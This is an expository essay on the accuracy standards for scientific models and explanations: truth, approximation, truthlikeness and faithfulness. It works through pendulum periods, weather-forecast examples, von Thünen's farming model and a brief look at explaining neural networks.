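# What standard of accuracy applies to scientific models and explanations: truth, approximation or faithfulness

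## What is judged when a model or an explanation is called accurate

A scientific model is something scientists study in place of another system or phenomenon, which is called its target. The model may be an equation, a diagram, a computer simulation or a physical replica. A scientific explanation answers a question about why or how something happens. Philosophers have argued for decades over how accurate models and explanations have to be, since almost all models and explanations include claims that are strictly false. Economists reason about buyers who know everything, and physicists about surfaces without friction. They know that no such buyers or surfaces exist, but they make these assumptions because the real cases are too complicated to work with.

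People who call a model or an explanation accurate may have truth, approximation or faithfulness in mind. A statement is true if things are as it describes them. Approximation concerns how far off a statement is and whether that is close enough for the purpose. Faithfulness concerns the conclusions people draw when they work something out about a model and apply the result to its target. The model is faithful to the degree that these conclusions are correct, provided its users interpret it in the way they have agreed to. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also call an explanation faithful to the degree that it correctly describes what a network does or how the network does it.

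### A pendulum and its period

School physics gives the time a pendulum takes for one full swing, there and back, as

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. For a pendulum 1 m long this comes to 2.006 s, or 2.01 s after rounding.

The formula has no term for the width of the swing, although wide swings take longer. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the middle with a force proportional to the sine of the angle, but the derivation replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. This hardly matters at 10 degrees, where the two differ by half a percent. At 60 degrees the angle is 21% larger than its sine, so the formula overestimates the pull and gives too short a time.

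Carvalhaes and Suppes (2008), in *Approximations for the period of the simple pendulum*, set out the exact result. It is T = (2/π)·K(k)·T₀, where k = sin(θ₀/2), θ₀ is the angle of release, and K is an integral that nobody can write in terms of elementary functions. They also derive a shortcut that fits on a pocket calculator:

T ≈ 4T₀ / (1 + q + 2√q), with q = cos(θ₀/2)

For a release at 10 degrees this gives 2.010 s, 0.19% longer than T₀, and for 60 degrees 2.153 s, 7.3% longer. The shortcut is also inexact, but it stays within 1% of the exact period up to about 163 degrees.

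The statement "the period is 2.006 s" is false at both angles. "The period is 2.01 s, to the nearest hundredth" is true at 10 degrees and false at 60. "The period is about two seconds" is true at 10 degrees and perhaps at 60, depending on how loosely one reads "about". One can often make a false statement true by making it vaguer, and a judge who asks only for truth would accept the result. This is a reason to ask also how large the error is and how informative the statement is.

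Some physicists accept T₀ as long as it is within 1% of the exact value, which holds up to about 23 degrees, but Carvalhaes and Suppes call the choice of range somewhat arbitrary. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any single standard fits every case, since an error of 10% may be a good result in one setting and a gross mismatch in another. The 0.19% error at 10 degrees doesn't matter to someone pushing a child on a swing, but a clockmaker who relied on T₀ for a pendulum swinging that wide would build a clock that loses 2 minutes and 44 seconds a day.

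### Why a model is not its formula

The formula for T₀ is a statement, so it can be true or false of a given pendulum. The model behind it is an imaginary object, a pendulum in which a particle with no size hangs from a rigid, massless rod and swings without resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists many kinds of things that scientists use as models, including imagined objects, mathematical structures, descriptions, and physical objects such as a small wooden car in a wind tunnel.

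It would be odd to call a wooden model of a car true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any model can be true depends on which parts of science one thinks are capable of truth. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022) grants that some models are not strictly false because they are not made up of statements, but she still calls them falsehoods because they misrepresent their targets. The label makes no practical difference. Engineers draw conclusions about a real car from the wooden model, and because those conclusions are right or wrong, faithfulness is the natural standard for models.

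A model is always faithful in some particular respect. A wooden model of a car has the shape of the real car but not its material. Even in the respect that interests an engineer, a model may take skill to read. For example, an engineer who measures the drag of the water on a 1:100 model of a ship cannot multiply by a hundred to get the drag on the ship. Anyone judging a model's faithfulness therefore has to know how its users read it. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty illustrates this in *Truth and Representation in Science* with an example from Nelson Goodman, in which a realistic painting is copied with the perspective reversed and each colour swapped for its complement. A viewer who knows the convention gets exactly the same information from the copy, so the two are equally faithful, even though the copy looks strange.

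An inaccurate model is still a model of its target. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom, for example, was inaccurate but still represented the atom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) treats allowing for such models as a test that any theory of representation must pass, because if only accurate models counted as representations, no model could misrepresent its target.

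### Approximation, idealization and abstraction

Scientists use terms such as "approximation" and "idealization" rather loosely for the different ways models depart from their targets. Norton proposes to distinguish the two by which system one is talking about. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target. "The pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing" is an approximation. A point mass on a massless string is an idealization, because it is a different pendulum that stands in for the one on the wall.

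His own example is a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. With a small friction coefficient k its speed after time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, v = gt, is very nearly right. Used this way, it is an approximation that describes the body in the medium inexactly. One can also introduce an imaginary second body that falls in a vacuum and obeys v = gt exactly. Norton calls this step promoting the approximation to an idealization. The reverse step always works, because one can discard the imaginary body and keep the inexact description. Promotion sometimes fails. The exponential law of growth describes a colony of bacteria more accurately as the colony gets larger, but an infinite colony cannot serve as the idealization, because the law then reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

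The same problem arises with the pendulum, whose period approaches T₀ as the swing narrows. A pendulum with no swing hangs still and has no period, so T₀ can't be its exact period. T₀ can be the exact period of a different system, such as an oscillator whose restoring force is strictly proportional to its displacement.

An approximation can be judged by the size of its error alone, but an idealized system has many properties besides the one of interest, and most of them may be nothing like the target's. An ideal pendulum, for example, has nearly the same period as a real one but never stops swinging. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if one wants to know how blocks stack, but not if one wants to know how they float.

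Norton calls the system itself the "idealization". Many writers use the word for the false assumption that introduces the system, which makes it easier to list what is false in a model, and they call the system the idealized system. In that usage, "the bob has no size" is an idealization. The error it introduces can be very small. A calculation from the moment of inertia shows that a solid ball 4 cm across, hung on a light string with its centre 1 m from the pivot, has a period less than 0.01% longer than that of a point mass. The exact periods given earlier are exact only for the ideal pendulum. According to notes for a student experiment at University College Cork, students can treat a metal ball on a string as ideal if the ball is much heavier than the string and the string is much longer than the ball is wide.

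Abstraction means leaving something out without asserting anything false. The pendulum formula has no term for the colour of the bob, and nobody would call that an error. Air resistance is harder to classify. Chakravartty counts its omission from the pendulum model as an abstraction, because a pendulum in a vacuum would fit the description perfectly. Carvalhaes and Suppes, however, assume outright that damping has no effect on the motion, which is false for a pendulum in an ordinary room. Chakravartty's example of an idealization is Newton's assumption, in deriving Kepler's laws, that the sun is at rest, which by Newton's own theory would require the sun to have infinite mass.

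The disagreement mostly goes away once one asks what the user concludes from the model. Leaving out air resistance makes very little difference to the pendulum's period, but a user who concludes that the pendulum will still be swinging next week has treated the omission as a claim that there is no air resistance, which is false.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation claims that one thing accounts for another, and this claim can be false even when every fact cited is true. Suppose somebody asks why a pendulum has a period of two seconds and is told "because the bob weighs half a kilogram". Both facts may be true, but the explanation is wrong because the weight does not affect the period. Which thing explains which also matters. The length can be calculated from the period as easily as the period from the length, but the two-second period does not explain why the pendulum is 1 m long.

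One can test such a claim by intervening, which means setting one part of a system to a chosen value and observing what changes. Shortening the pendulum from 1 m to 25 cm halves its period, while swapping the bob for a heavier one of the same size leaves the period unchanged.

The change has to be a clean one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the needle of a barometer and also brings on a storm. Someone who sees a low reading has good reason to expect a storm. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has none. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it. With X for the reading and Y for the storm,

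P(Y | X = low) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = low)) = P(Y)

Pearl describes a system with a set of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on X is to replace the equation for X with "X = x" and leave the others unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward sets out conditions an intervention must meet. It must take over completely from whatever normally controls X. It must not affect the outcome Y by a route that bypasses X, as when patients recover because they were given a pill and not because of the drug in it. It must not share a cause with Y by such a route, and it must leave the other causes of Y as they were.

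Interventions can show that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the weight of its bob. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation that relies on a massless string can be good, and interventions do not settle that question.

### Neural networks as a target

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A small example in the University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025), a set of course slides, takes a picture of a handwritten digit as 784 numbers, one for each pixel. These feed a layer of 16 units, which feeds another layer of 16, which feeds 10 outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. As Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* describes the procedure, each unit multiplies every number that comes in by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function:

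a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Activations differ from one picture to the next, but this small network's 13,002 weights and biases stay the same after training.

Training sets these values. It starts from random ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the right answer a little more likely. The networks behind chatbots work with text and have billions or even trillions of these values, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). Their developers design the training, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

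A neural network is a strange thing to explain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Interventions are also far cleaner than with barometers or patients, because researchers can overwrite a single activation and leave every weight in place.

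Yet the numbers do not amount to an explanation, and even the interventions can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a network stored a concept in one place, but could still change the network's information about that concept by editing a different place. In other cases, they switched off one part and other parts took over its function.

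Accuracy also depends on what an explanation is meant to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match the network's own. A sealed device that calculates pendulum periods could be explained in the first way but not the second. If it evaluated the integral, someone who believed that it used the pocket-calculator shortcut would be wrong about its method but would still predict its answers to within 1% for any release below 163 degrees.

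### The order of the questions

Someone who has to judge a model or an explanation can take the questions in this order:

1. Say what is up for judgement and what its target is. "The pendulum formula is accurate" may refer to a number, to an ideal pendulum, or to an account of why a clock runs slow.
2. For a statement, work out how far it lies from the truth, and decide whether it should get credit only for being close or also for being informative.
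3. For a model, settle how its users read it, and then check the conclusions they draw about the target.
4. For an explanation, list the assumptions that are false and decide whether they may stay.
5. If the explanation describes a mechanism (parts whose organized activity produces the phenomenon), find out whether this mechanism is really at work or merely could be.
6. If the target is a neural network, choose whether the outputs or the inner steps have to match, measure the match by intervening, and make sure that a good score does not have some other source. Whether the explanation also holds for the world outside the network is a separate matter, and it comes last.

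## Measuring how close a false statement is to the truth

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about some question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) introduces the idea with examples like these about the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. Nine and nine billion are both wrong, but nine is much closer. Among true answers, "between seven and nine" is more informative than "zero or more". "There are nine planets" is false, but it seems closer to the whole truth than the true statement "the number of planets is not nine", which gives almost no information.

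The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that science aims at truth and makes progress even though most of its theories are false. These views are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes a passage in which Popper wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true either, but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

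The error in a single number, such as the period of a pendulum, is the difference between the stated value and the true one. A theory contains many claims, some right and some wrong, and it is much less clear how to combine them into one measure of closeness to the truth.

### Popper's definition

Popper proposed in 1963 to look at everything that follows from a theory. Some of these consequences are true and the rest are false. Write A_T for the true consequences of theory A and A_F for its false ones. Then A is closer to the truth than B if

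B_T ⊆ A_T and A_F ⊆ B_F,

and at least one of the two sets differs between the theories. In words, A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and it does better than B on at least one of these counts. The definition puts the whole truth above every other theory. Among true theories, it puts those that entail more above those that entail less.

Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails completely for false theories. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved this independently in 1974, and *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith 1984) also credits John Harris. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) sets out the proof, which has two steps. It starts with two false theories, A and B. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f.

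1. Suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Then "t and f" also follows from A, and it is false because f is false. It cannot follow from B, because then t would follow from B as well. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. Consider "if f then g", which logicians count as true whenever f is false. It follows from B, because g does. It cannot follow from A, because A entails f and would then entail g too. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

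To be closer to the truth than B, A would need either extra truths without extra falsehoods or fewer falsehoods without fewer truths. Step 1 rules out the first option, and step 2 rules out the second.

A standard example from this literature illustrates the result. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy, and that two forecasts were "hot, rainy and still" and "cold, dry and still". The first forecast surely did better. It has a true consequence, "it is hot", and a false one, "it is hot and still", that the second lacks. But the second also has a true consequence that the first lacks, "if it is still, then it is dry", which is true only because today is windy.

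Counting a false statement's true and false consequences doesn't show how close it is to the truth. Three yes-or-no weather conditions give eight possible states, and a statement, apart from its wording, is defined by which of those states it allows. Any false forecast that settles all three conditions has exactly 64 true and 64 false consequences, no matter how many of the conditions it gets wrong.

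If we compared theories by their true consequences alone, as Popper considered doing, adding anything to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would then count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, still defends the original definition as a Pareto criterion, a rule that prefers whatever is better in some respect and worse in none. Such a rule can be sound and still give useless results if one applies it to the wrong respects.

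### Counting only relevant consequences

The proof depends on sentences such as "t and f" and "if f then g". Nobody would list these among the things a theory got right or wrong, because they only combine t, f and g. One repair is therefore to keep Popper's comparison but count only relevant consequences.

It is hard to say which of a theory's consequences are relevant. If only basic claims such as "hot" and "dry" count, then "hot or rainy" has no relevant consequences, and neither does the empty statement "hot or not hot", so one can't recover what a theory claims from its list of relevant consequences. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also count "or" statements built from basic claims, as long as every part is needed for the statement to follow from the theory. When it is hot and rainy, "hot and dry" is then closer to the truth than "dry", because it adds a truth, and "dry" is closer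 than "cold and dry", which adds a falsehood. Popper's definition gives neither result.

On the simple version of this account, every false theory still ranks below "hot or not hot". Schurz and Weingartner avoid this by giving each relevant consequence a weight and adding up the weights, which works only if the list of consequences is finite. The method also needs extending to the richer languages in which scientists state real theories. *Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta‑inductive probability optimization* (Schurz 2021) distinguishes accounts that treat a theory as a conjunction of parts from those that treat it as a disjunction of possibilities. Accounts of the second kind provide the other repair.

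### Measuring the distance between possible states

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently proposed starting from the similarity between possible states of affairs. In the weather example, a state's distance from the actual one is the number of conditions on which the two differ. The actual state has distance 0, three states have distance 1, three have distance 2, and "cold, dry, still" has distance 3.

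A statement usually allows several states. "Hot and rainy" leaves the wind open, so it allows the actual state, at distance 0, and another at distance 1. The average distance is 0.5, and Tichý took this average as the statement's distance from the truth. The table also gives two rival measures, which combine the distance to the nearest allowed state with either the distance to the farthest one or the sum of all the distances.

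| Statement | True? | Distances of allowed states | Average | (min + max)/2 | (min + sum)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hot, rainy, still | no | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| hot | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| hot or rainy | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.17 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| hot or not hot | yes | all eight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
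| cold | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| cold and dry | no | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| cold, dry, still | no | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". These must be errors, since the four distances add up to 4 for "hot" and 8 for "cold", which makes the averages 1 and 2.

On the average measure, the false forecast "hot, rainy, still" is as close to the truth as the true statement "hot" and closer than the true statement "hot or rainy". This seems right because, although the forecast is wrong about the wind, someone who believed it would know more about the weather than someone who knew only that it was hot or rainy. The measure also places some false statements closer to the truth than others, as Popper wanted, and making a false statement more specific can move it closer to the truth or further away.

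### Where the average misbehaves

Averaging the errors across the possibilities a statement allows can rank a less informative true statement as closer to the truth than a more informative one, contrary to what one would expect. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Hot, dry or windy" has an average distance of 1.43 from the truth. "Hot or dry" is also true and more informative, but its average is 1.5, because the extra information rules out "cold, rainy, windy", which is only one error away from the truth. The true statement "Either it is hot, rainy and windy, or it is cold and dry" averages 1.67, which is worse even than the 1.5 for a statement that rules nothing out.

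Two rivals to the average measure never rank a true statement below the empty one, which rules nothing out. Hilpinen compared statements by their nearest and farthest states without combining the two distances into one number, so no false statement could rank above a true one. Ilkka Niiniluoto's min-max measure removed that restriction by averaging the two distances. But both measures ignore the states in between. If three conditions all hold, "at least two of the three conditions hold, or none do" and "at most one holds, or all three do" are both true, and both score 1.5 on min-max. Yet most of the states that the first allows are near the truth and most of those that the second allows are far from it, so the average distances over all their allowed states are 1.2 and 1.8.

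The sum alone mostly reflects how little a statement rules out. "Cold" has a sum of 8 and "cold, dry, still" only 3, although the second adds two more errors. Niiniluoto therefore combined the sum with the distance of the nearest state. More informative truths now always do better, but "cold, dry, still" scores 3.0 and "cold and dry" 3.5, so a further error still improves the score. Much of this depends on the weights. If one divides the nearest distance by 3 and the sum by 12, their largest possible values, and weights the two equally, the scores become 0.63 and 0.54, and "cold and dry" correctly does better.

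The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* gives three principles that only averaging satisfies:

- If all the states a statement allows are equally far from the truth, the statement is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing an allowed state with one that is at least as close never makes the statement worse.
- The size of the change depends only on the distances of the two states and on how many states the statement allows.

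These principles are attractive, but if one measures closeness to the truth by averaging and also insists that more informative truths are always closer, then no false statement can be closer to the truth than a true one, even if the true one is empty.

The planets example gives one reason to give up the insistence. The false answers "10 to 20", "11 to 20" and so on up to "20" get worse as they become more precise. Adding "or 8" to each makes them all true, and it would be odd if these true answers improved with each step while the original answers got worse. The argument supports averaging only in part, because the average distance of the true answers rises from 6.4 to 8.4 and then falls to 6 for "8 or 20". Still, averaging seems the best of the three for a judge who wants to rank a near miss above an empty truth, though it must be used carefully with true statements that leave a remote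 possibility open.

### Miller's objection from language

Miller had a deeper objection, which applies to all three measures. They start from a list of conditions, and the result depends on which conditions are on the list. Keep "hot", but replace "rainy" and "windy" with two invented terms:

Minnesotan = hot if and only if rainy

Arizonan = hot if and only if windy

Minnesotan weather is thus either hot and rainy or cold and dry. The new terms can describe all eight weather states, and the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

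| Statement | In the new terms | Errors, old terms | Errors, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The best of the three statements has become the worst. The average for the simple statement "rainy" rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the same as for the empty statement, although neither the weather nor the truth of any statement has changed. The old terms can also be defined from the new ones ("rainy" means "hot if and only if Minnesotan"), so one can't dismiss the new terms as mere compounds of the old.

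One reply is that some properties are more basic than others. Rain wets the ground whether the day is hot or cold, while Minnesotan weather wets it only when the day is hot, so "rainy", unlike "Minnesotan", appears to pick out something with a uniform effect. Britton argues in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* that any adequate answer needs a theory of properties like this. He disagrees with Eric Barnes, who hoped that facts about what people can know would be enough.

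This works well for rain, but it is harder to apply to a developed science. Physicists can build classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum, and it isn't obvious which pair is more basic. Chakravartty describes a similar difficulty for measuring likeness by place in a tree of types, where dolphins are nearer to whales than to tuna. This approach seems to need a single correct tree for all of nature. But Oddie (1996), in *Truthlikeness*, points out that arguments like Miller's would also undermine similarity in general, confirmation, and the fit of a theory to data.

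Tichý replied in 1978 that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the old vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, but their supposed translations into the new one differ in three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are close to it, at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves two forecasters who use different vocabularies for the same weather with no common ranking of their forecasts.

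Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, starts from measurement errors and turns the weather conditions into quantities, with +1 for a typical hot day and −1 for a typical cold one. "Minnesotan" becomes heat multiplied by rain, and "Arizonan" heat multiplied by wind. If the errors in heat, rain and wind are independent and equal in size, the errors in heat, "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are not independent, because an error in heat affects all three. A calculation that allows for this gives "cold, rainy, windy" a penalty of 4 and "cold, dry, still" a penalty of 12 in both vocabularies. The first forecast's three errors in the new terms therefore all come from one error about the temperature.

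Eyre admits that the ranking can reverse under different assumptions about the errors. His reply therefore replaces the choice of vocabulary with a choice about which errors are independent, which scientists can at least investigate by studying their instruments.

The measure of distance can also depend on the question. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) compares answers only within a fixed set of possible answers to one question, and does not try to rank a theory of quantum mechanics against Darwinian evolution. Even then, a single rule for distance rarely fits every question. If a house contains 90 human legs and everyone in it has two, 94 seems a better answer than 91, because the number of legs cannot be odd. If the true sum is 8 dollars, answers of 4 and 16 are equally far off by ratio, but 16 is twice as far off by subtraction.

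This is the most practical reply for a judge. A farmer who wants to know about heat, rain and wind does not need the term "Minnesotan". A climatologist may well ask whether heat and rain go together, and "cold and dry" gets that pattern right while "cold and rainy" does not. The two rankings do not conflict, because they apply to different questions.

Specifying the question also helps with Jerrold Aronson's complaint, reported by Chakravartty, that a statement's score depends on conditions it doesn't mention. Adding a fourth weather condition, for example, raises the average for "hot" from 1.0 to 1.5. That increase is reasonable only if somebody asked about the fourth condition.

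However, Popper hoped to say that Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's overall, and not only on a particular question. That claim still requires some questions to be more fundamental than others, which brings back the problem of privileged properties.

### Approximate truth and the realism debate

Truthlikeness depends on both how correct and how informative a statement is, while approximate truth depends only on how close the statement is to being true. In the weather example, approximate truth can be measured by the distance from the actual weather to the nearest state the statement allows. Every true statement then gets a perfect score of 0, including the uninformative "hot or not hot", while "hot, rainy, still" scores 1.

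Being approximately true is also different from being vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* uses the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise, clearly false, and close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague and may be more true than false, but it is a poorer answer to the question of his height.

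Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores quantitative claims between 0 and 1 based on the gap between the stated value and the value that the evidence supports, divided by a chosen scale. For a pendulum released at 60 degrees, the simple formula for the period is off by 0.147 s. The formula scores 0.27 if the score falls linearly to 0 at an error of 0.2 s, and 0.85 if it falls to 0 at 1 s. Romero gives no unique way to choose the scale. He averages the scores of separate claims, weighted by relevance, so several accurate claims can offset one important error. Anyone judging a theory should therefore look at the separate scores as well as the average.

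Approximate truth matters most in the debate over scientific realism, the view that the best theories truly describe the world, including the parts nobody can observe. Realists can't claim that these theories are true in every detail, so many claim that the theories are approximately true, and that this best explains why their predictions are so accurate. That claim is only as clear as the notion of approximate truth. Chakravartty quotes Stathis Psillos's formulation, on which a description is approximately true of a state if it is exactly true of another state and specific conditions of approximation link the two. The pendulum formula fits this well, since it is exactly true of an ideal oscillator, which a real pendulum resembles when its swing is narrow.

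Chakravartty objects that "conditions of approximation" is too vague to help without further work. He argues that the conditions differ between abstraction and idealization. An abstraction, which only leaves factors out, gets closer to the truth as it includes more of the relevant ones. An idealization, which distorts its target, needs a different standard, which raises the question of how a model resembles its target. The formula also doesn't require a description to be informative. A realist who wants approximate truth to explain successful predictions has to add that requirement, because no predictions follow from an empty statement.

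### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

All the scores so far assume that the judge knows what the weather is. Critics of truthlikeness object that we can measure how close we are to the truth only if we already know it, and then we don't need the measurement.

The usual answer is that one can estimate a quantity without knowing it. List the possible complete truths C₁, C₂ and so on, work out how truthlike statement A would be if each were the case, and weight the results by how probable each is on the evidence e:

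expected truthlikeness of A = Σ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e)

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow an 80% chance of being hot, 70% of being rainy and 60% of being windy, all independently. On the average distance measure, a lower number means a statement is closer to the truth. Saying "hot" adds 0.2 to the expected distance, because it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and saying nothing about a condition adds 0.5.

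| Statement | Probability | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| hot or not hot | 100% | 1.5 |
| hot | 80% | 1.2 |
| hot and rainy | 56% | 1.0 |
| hot, rainy, windy | 34% | 0.9 |
| hot, rainy, still | 22% | 1.1 |

The statement in the table that scores best on this measure is probably false, and the one most likely to be true scores worst. Probability measures how likely a statement is to be true, not how close it is to the truth, and is usually higher for statements that say less. Popper complained that people often confused the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness*, a statement can have a probability of zero and still score well. For example, we know that the solar system doesn't have seven planets, but "seven" is only one away from the right number.

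The estimate of truthlikeness is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it, and true evidence can move beliefs further from the truth. Suppose somebody believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, when there are actually 8. If they learn that there are more than 7, they will conclude that there are 100, and their average distance from the truth will rise from 46.5 to 92. In a simple logical framework, however, expected truthlikeness approaches actual truthlikeness as evidence accumulates, provided that every kind of thing that exists is eventually observed. Philosophers have worked this out in detail only for languages that describe the properties of things but not their relations to each other.

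Some philosophers prefer to score the forecaster's probabilities directly. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the facts, counting 1 for what is true and 0 for what is false. In its basic form it ignores how far a wrong answer is from the truth, so someone certain that there are nine planets gets the same score as someone certain that there are nine billion. Graham Oddie argued in 2019 that this is hard to fix. A good scoring rule should never lead people to expect a better score from probabilities other than their own. Oddie showed that, on weak assumptions, no such rule can also respect proximity, the principle that narrowing an answer to the candidates nearest the truth does not make it less accurate. Mărginean replies that one can give up proximity, or restrict which statements enter the score, and keep a single measure for both purposes. But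 proximity matters a lot to a judge who cares about near misses, so it seems safer to report the probabilities and the distances separately.

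## Judging how faithfully a model represents its target

Most philosophers of science, including Contessa in *Scientific Models and Representation*, judge a model as they would a map, by how well it represents part of the world. A model is not made up of statements, unlike a weather forecast, which is true or false and so can be judged by how far it is from the truth.

### Whether a model can be true

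In *Models and the locus of their truth*, Mäki argues that some models can be true. His example is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's 1826 model of farming. Von Thünen imagined a town in the middle of a flat, evenly fertile plain, with no navigable river and no contact with the outside world. The farmers know everything relevant and want the largest possible income. They produce milk and vegetables near the town because these spoil quickly, and grain further out. At the edge they raise cattle, which can walk to market, so the different kinds of farming form rings around the town.

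Some invented figures show how the rings arise. Suppose that a hectare of vegetables earns 100 a year, less 10 for every kilometre to the town, while a hectare of grain earns 40, less 2 for every kilometre. At a distance of d kilometres, vegetables earn more if 100 − 10d is greater than 40 − 2d, so farmers grow them up to 7.5 km from the town. Beyond that, they grow grain out to 20 km, where it earns nothing.

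No real plain is like this, and real farmland seldom forms neat rings. Mäki argues that the false assumptions remove rivers, hills, differences in soil and everything else that affects farming, so that distance acts alone. The remaining mechanism, by which distance shapes land use through transport costs and land values, can be true. Von Thünen wrote that the same principle is at work in reality, where other influences alter its effects. Mäki calls this a partial truth because it concerns one cause among many. It need not be approximate, since the claim about that one cause may be entirely correct.

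The philosopher Ronald Giere held that only statements can be true, and that models are abstract objects rather than statements. In his view, a "theoretical hypothesis", a statement that the model and the target are similar in certain ways, can be true or false. Mäki replies that thoughts and abstract objects may also be capable of truth, and as a compromise he suggests putting the mechanism into a sentence.

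This makes little difference to a judge, because either way someone has to write down a claim such as "distance shapes land use through the cost of transport" and check it against real farms. In the example, halving all transport costs moves the edge of the vegetable ring from 7.5 km to 15 km. One could look for a similar shift after a railway opens, even in a region that never had rings.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose which part of the model counts. Mäki has the modeller do this in a commentary that explains what each part is for. But a modeller who writes the commentary after seeing the results can claim that whatever went wrong was never meant to count, so anyone judging the model should ask for the commentary beforehand.

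### Representing something and representing it accurately

An inaccurate model, such as Thomson's model of the atom, is still a model of its target. In *Scientific Representation* (2022), James Nguyen and Roman Frigg therefore ask separately what makes something a model of a target and what makes that model accurate.

Likeness alone doesn't make something a model. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him. According to Putnam, the trail does not represent Churchill.

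On Contessa's account, something represents a target when a user takes it to stand for that target and adopts an interpretation, which is a set of rules for turning facts about it into claims about the target. Meeting these conditions is very easy, but representing the target faithfully is much harder. In one of Contessa's examples, a ripe tomato stands for a toboggan run, and a deeper red means a faster toboggan. The tomato would then represent the run, though most of the conclusions people drew from it would probably be false.

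### Similarity in stated respects and degrees

Giere held that a good model is similar to its target. Any two things are similar in some way, so he asked users to specify in which respects the model is similar to the target, and to what degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of the Earth and the Moon, whose positions and velocities are very close to those of two particles that attract each other under Newton's law of gravity. The respects are position and velocity, and the degree is "very close". Other differences, such as the particles' lack of oceans, don't matter. Giere later added that the choice of respects and degrees depends on who is using the model and for what purpose.

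This tells a judge what to check, but a model can pass by luck. Contessa imagines a theory on which a toboggan's speed depends on its colour. The theory might give the right speed for a red toboggan on a particular hill. The model would then be similar to its target in the one respect that matters, but nobody should rely on it.

The natural reply is to require a more systematic similarity, so that the model would also have given the right answer in different circumstances. The colour theory fails this requirement because it would give the wrong answer if the toboggan were repainted. Contessa doubts that the ordinary notion of similarity is precise enough to spell the requirement out. He thinks the best hope is to compare the structure of the model with that of the target, meaning the pattern of relations among their parts, but he says this needs more work. Even without a finished theory,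 we can apply the requirement by testing the model on other hills and toboggans.

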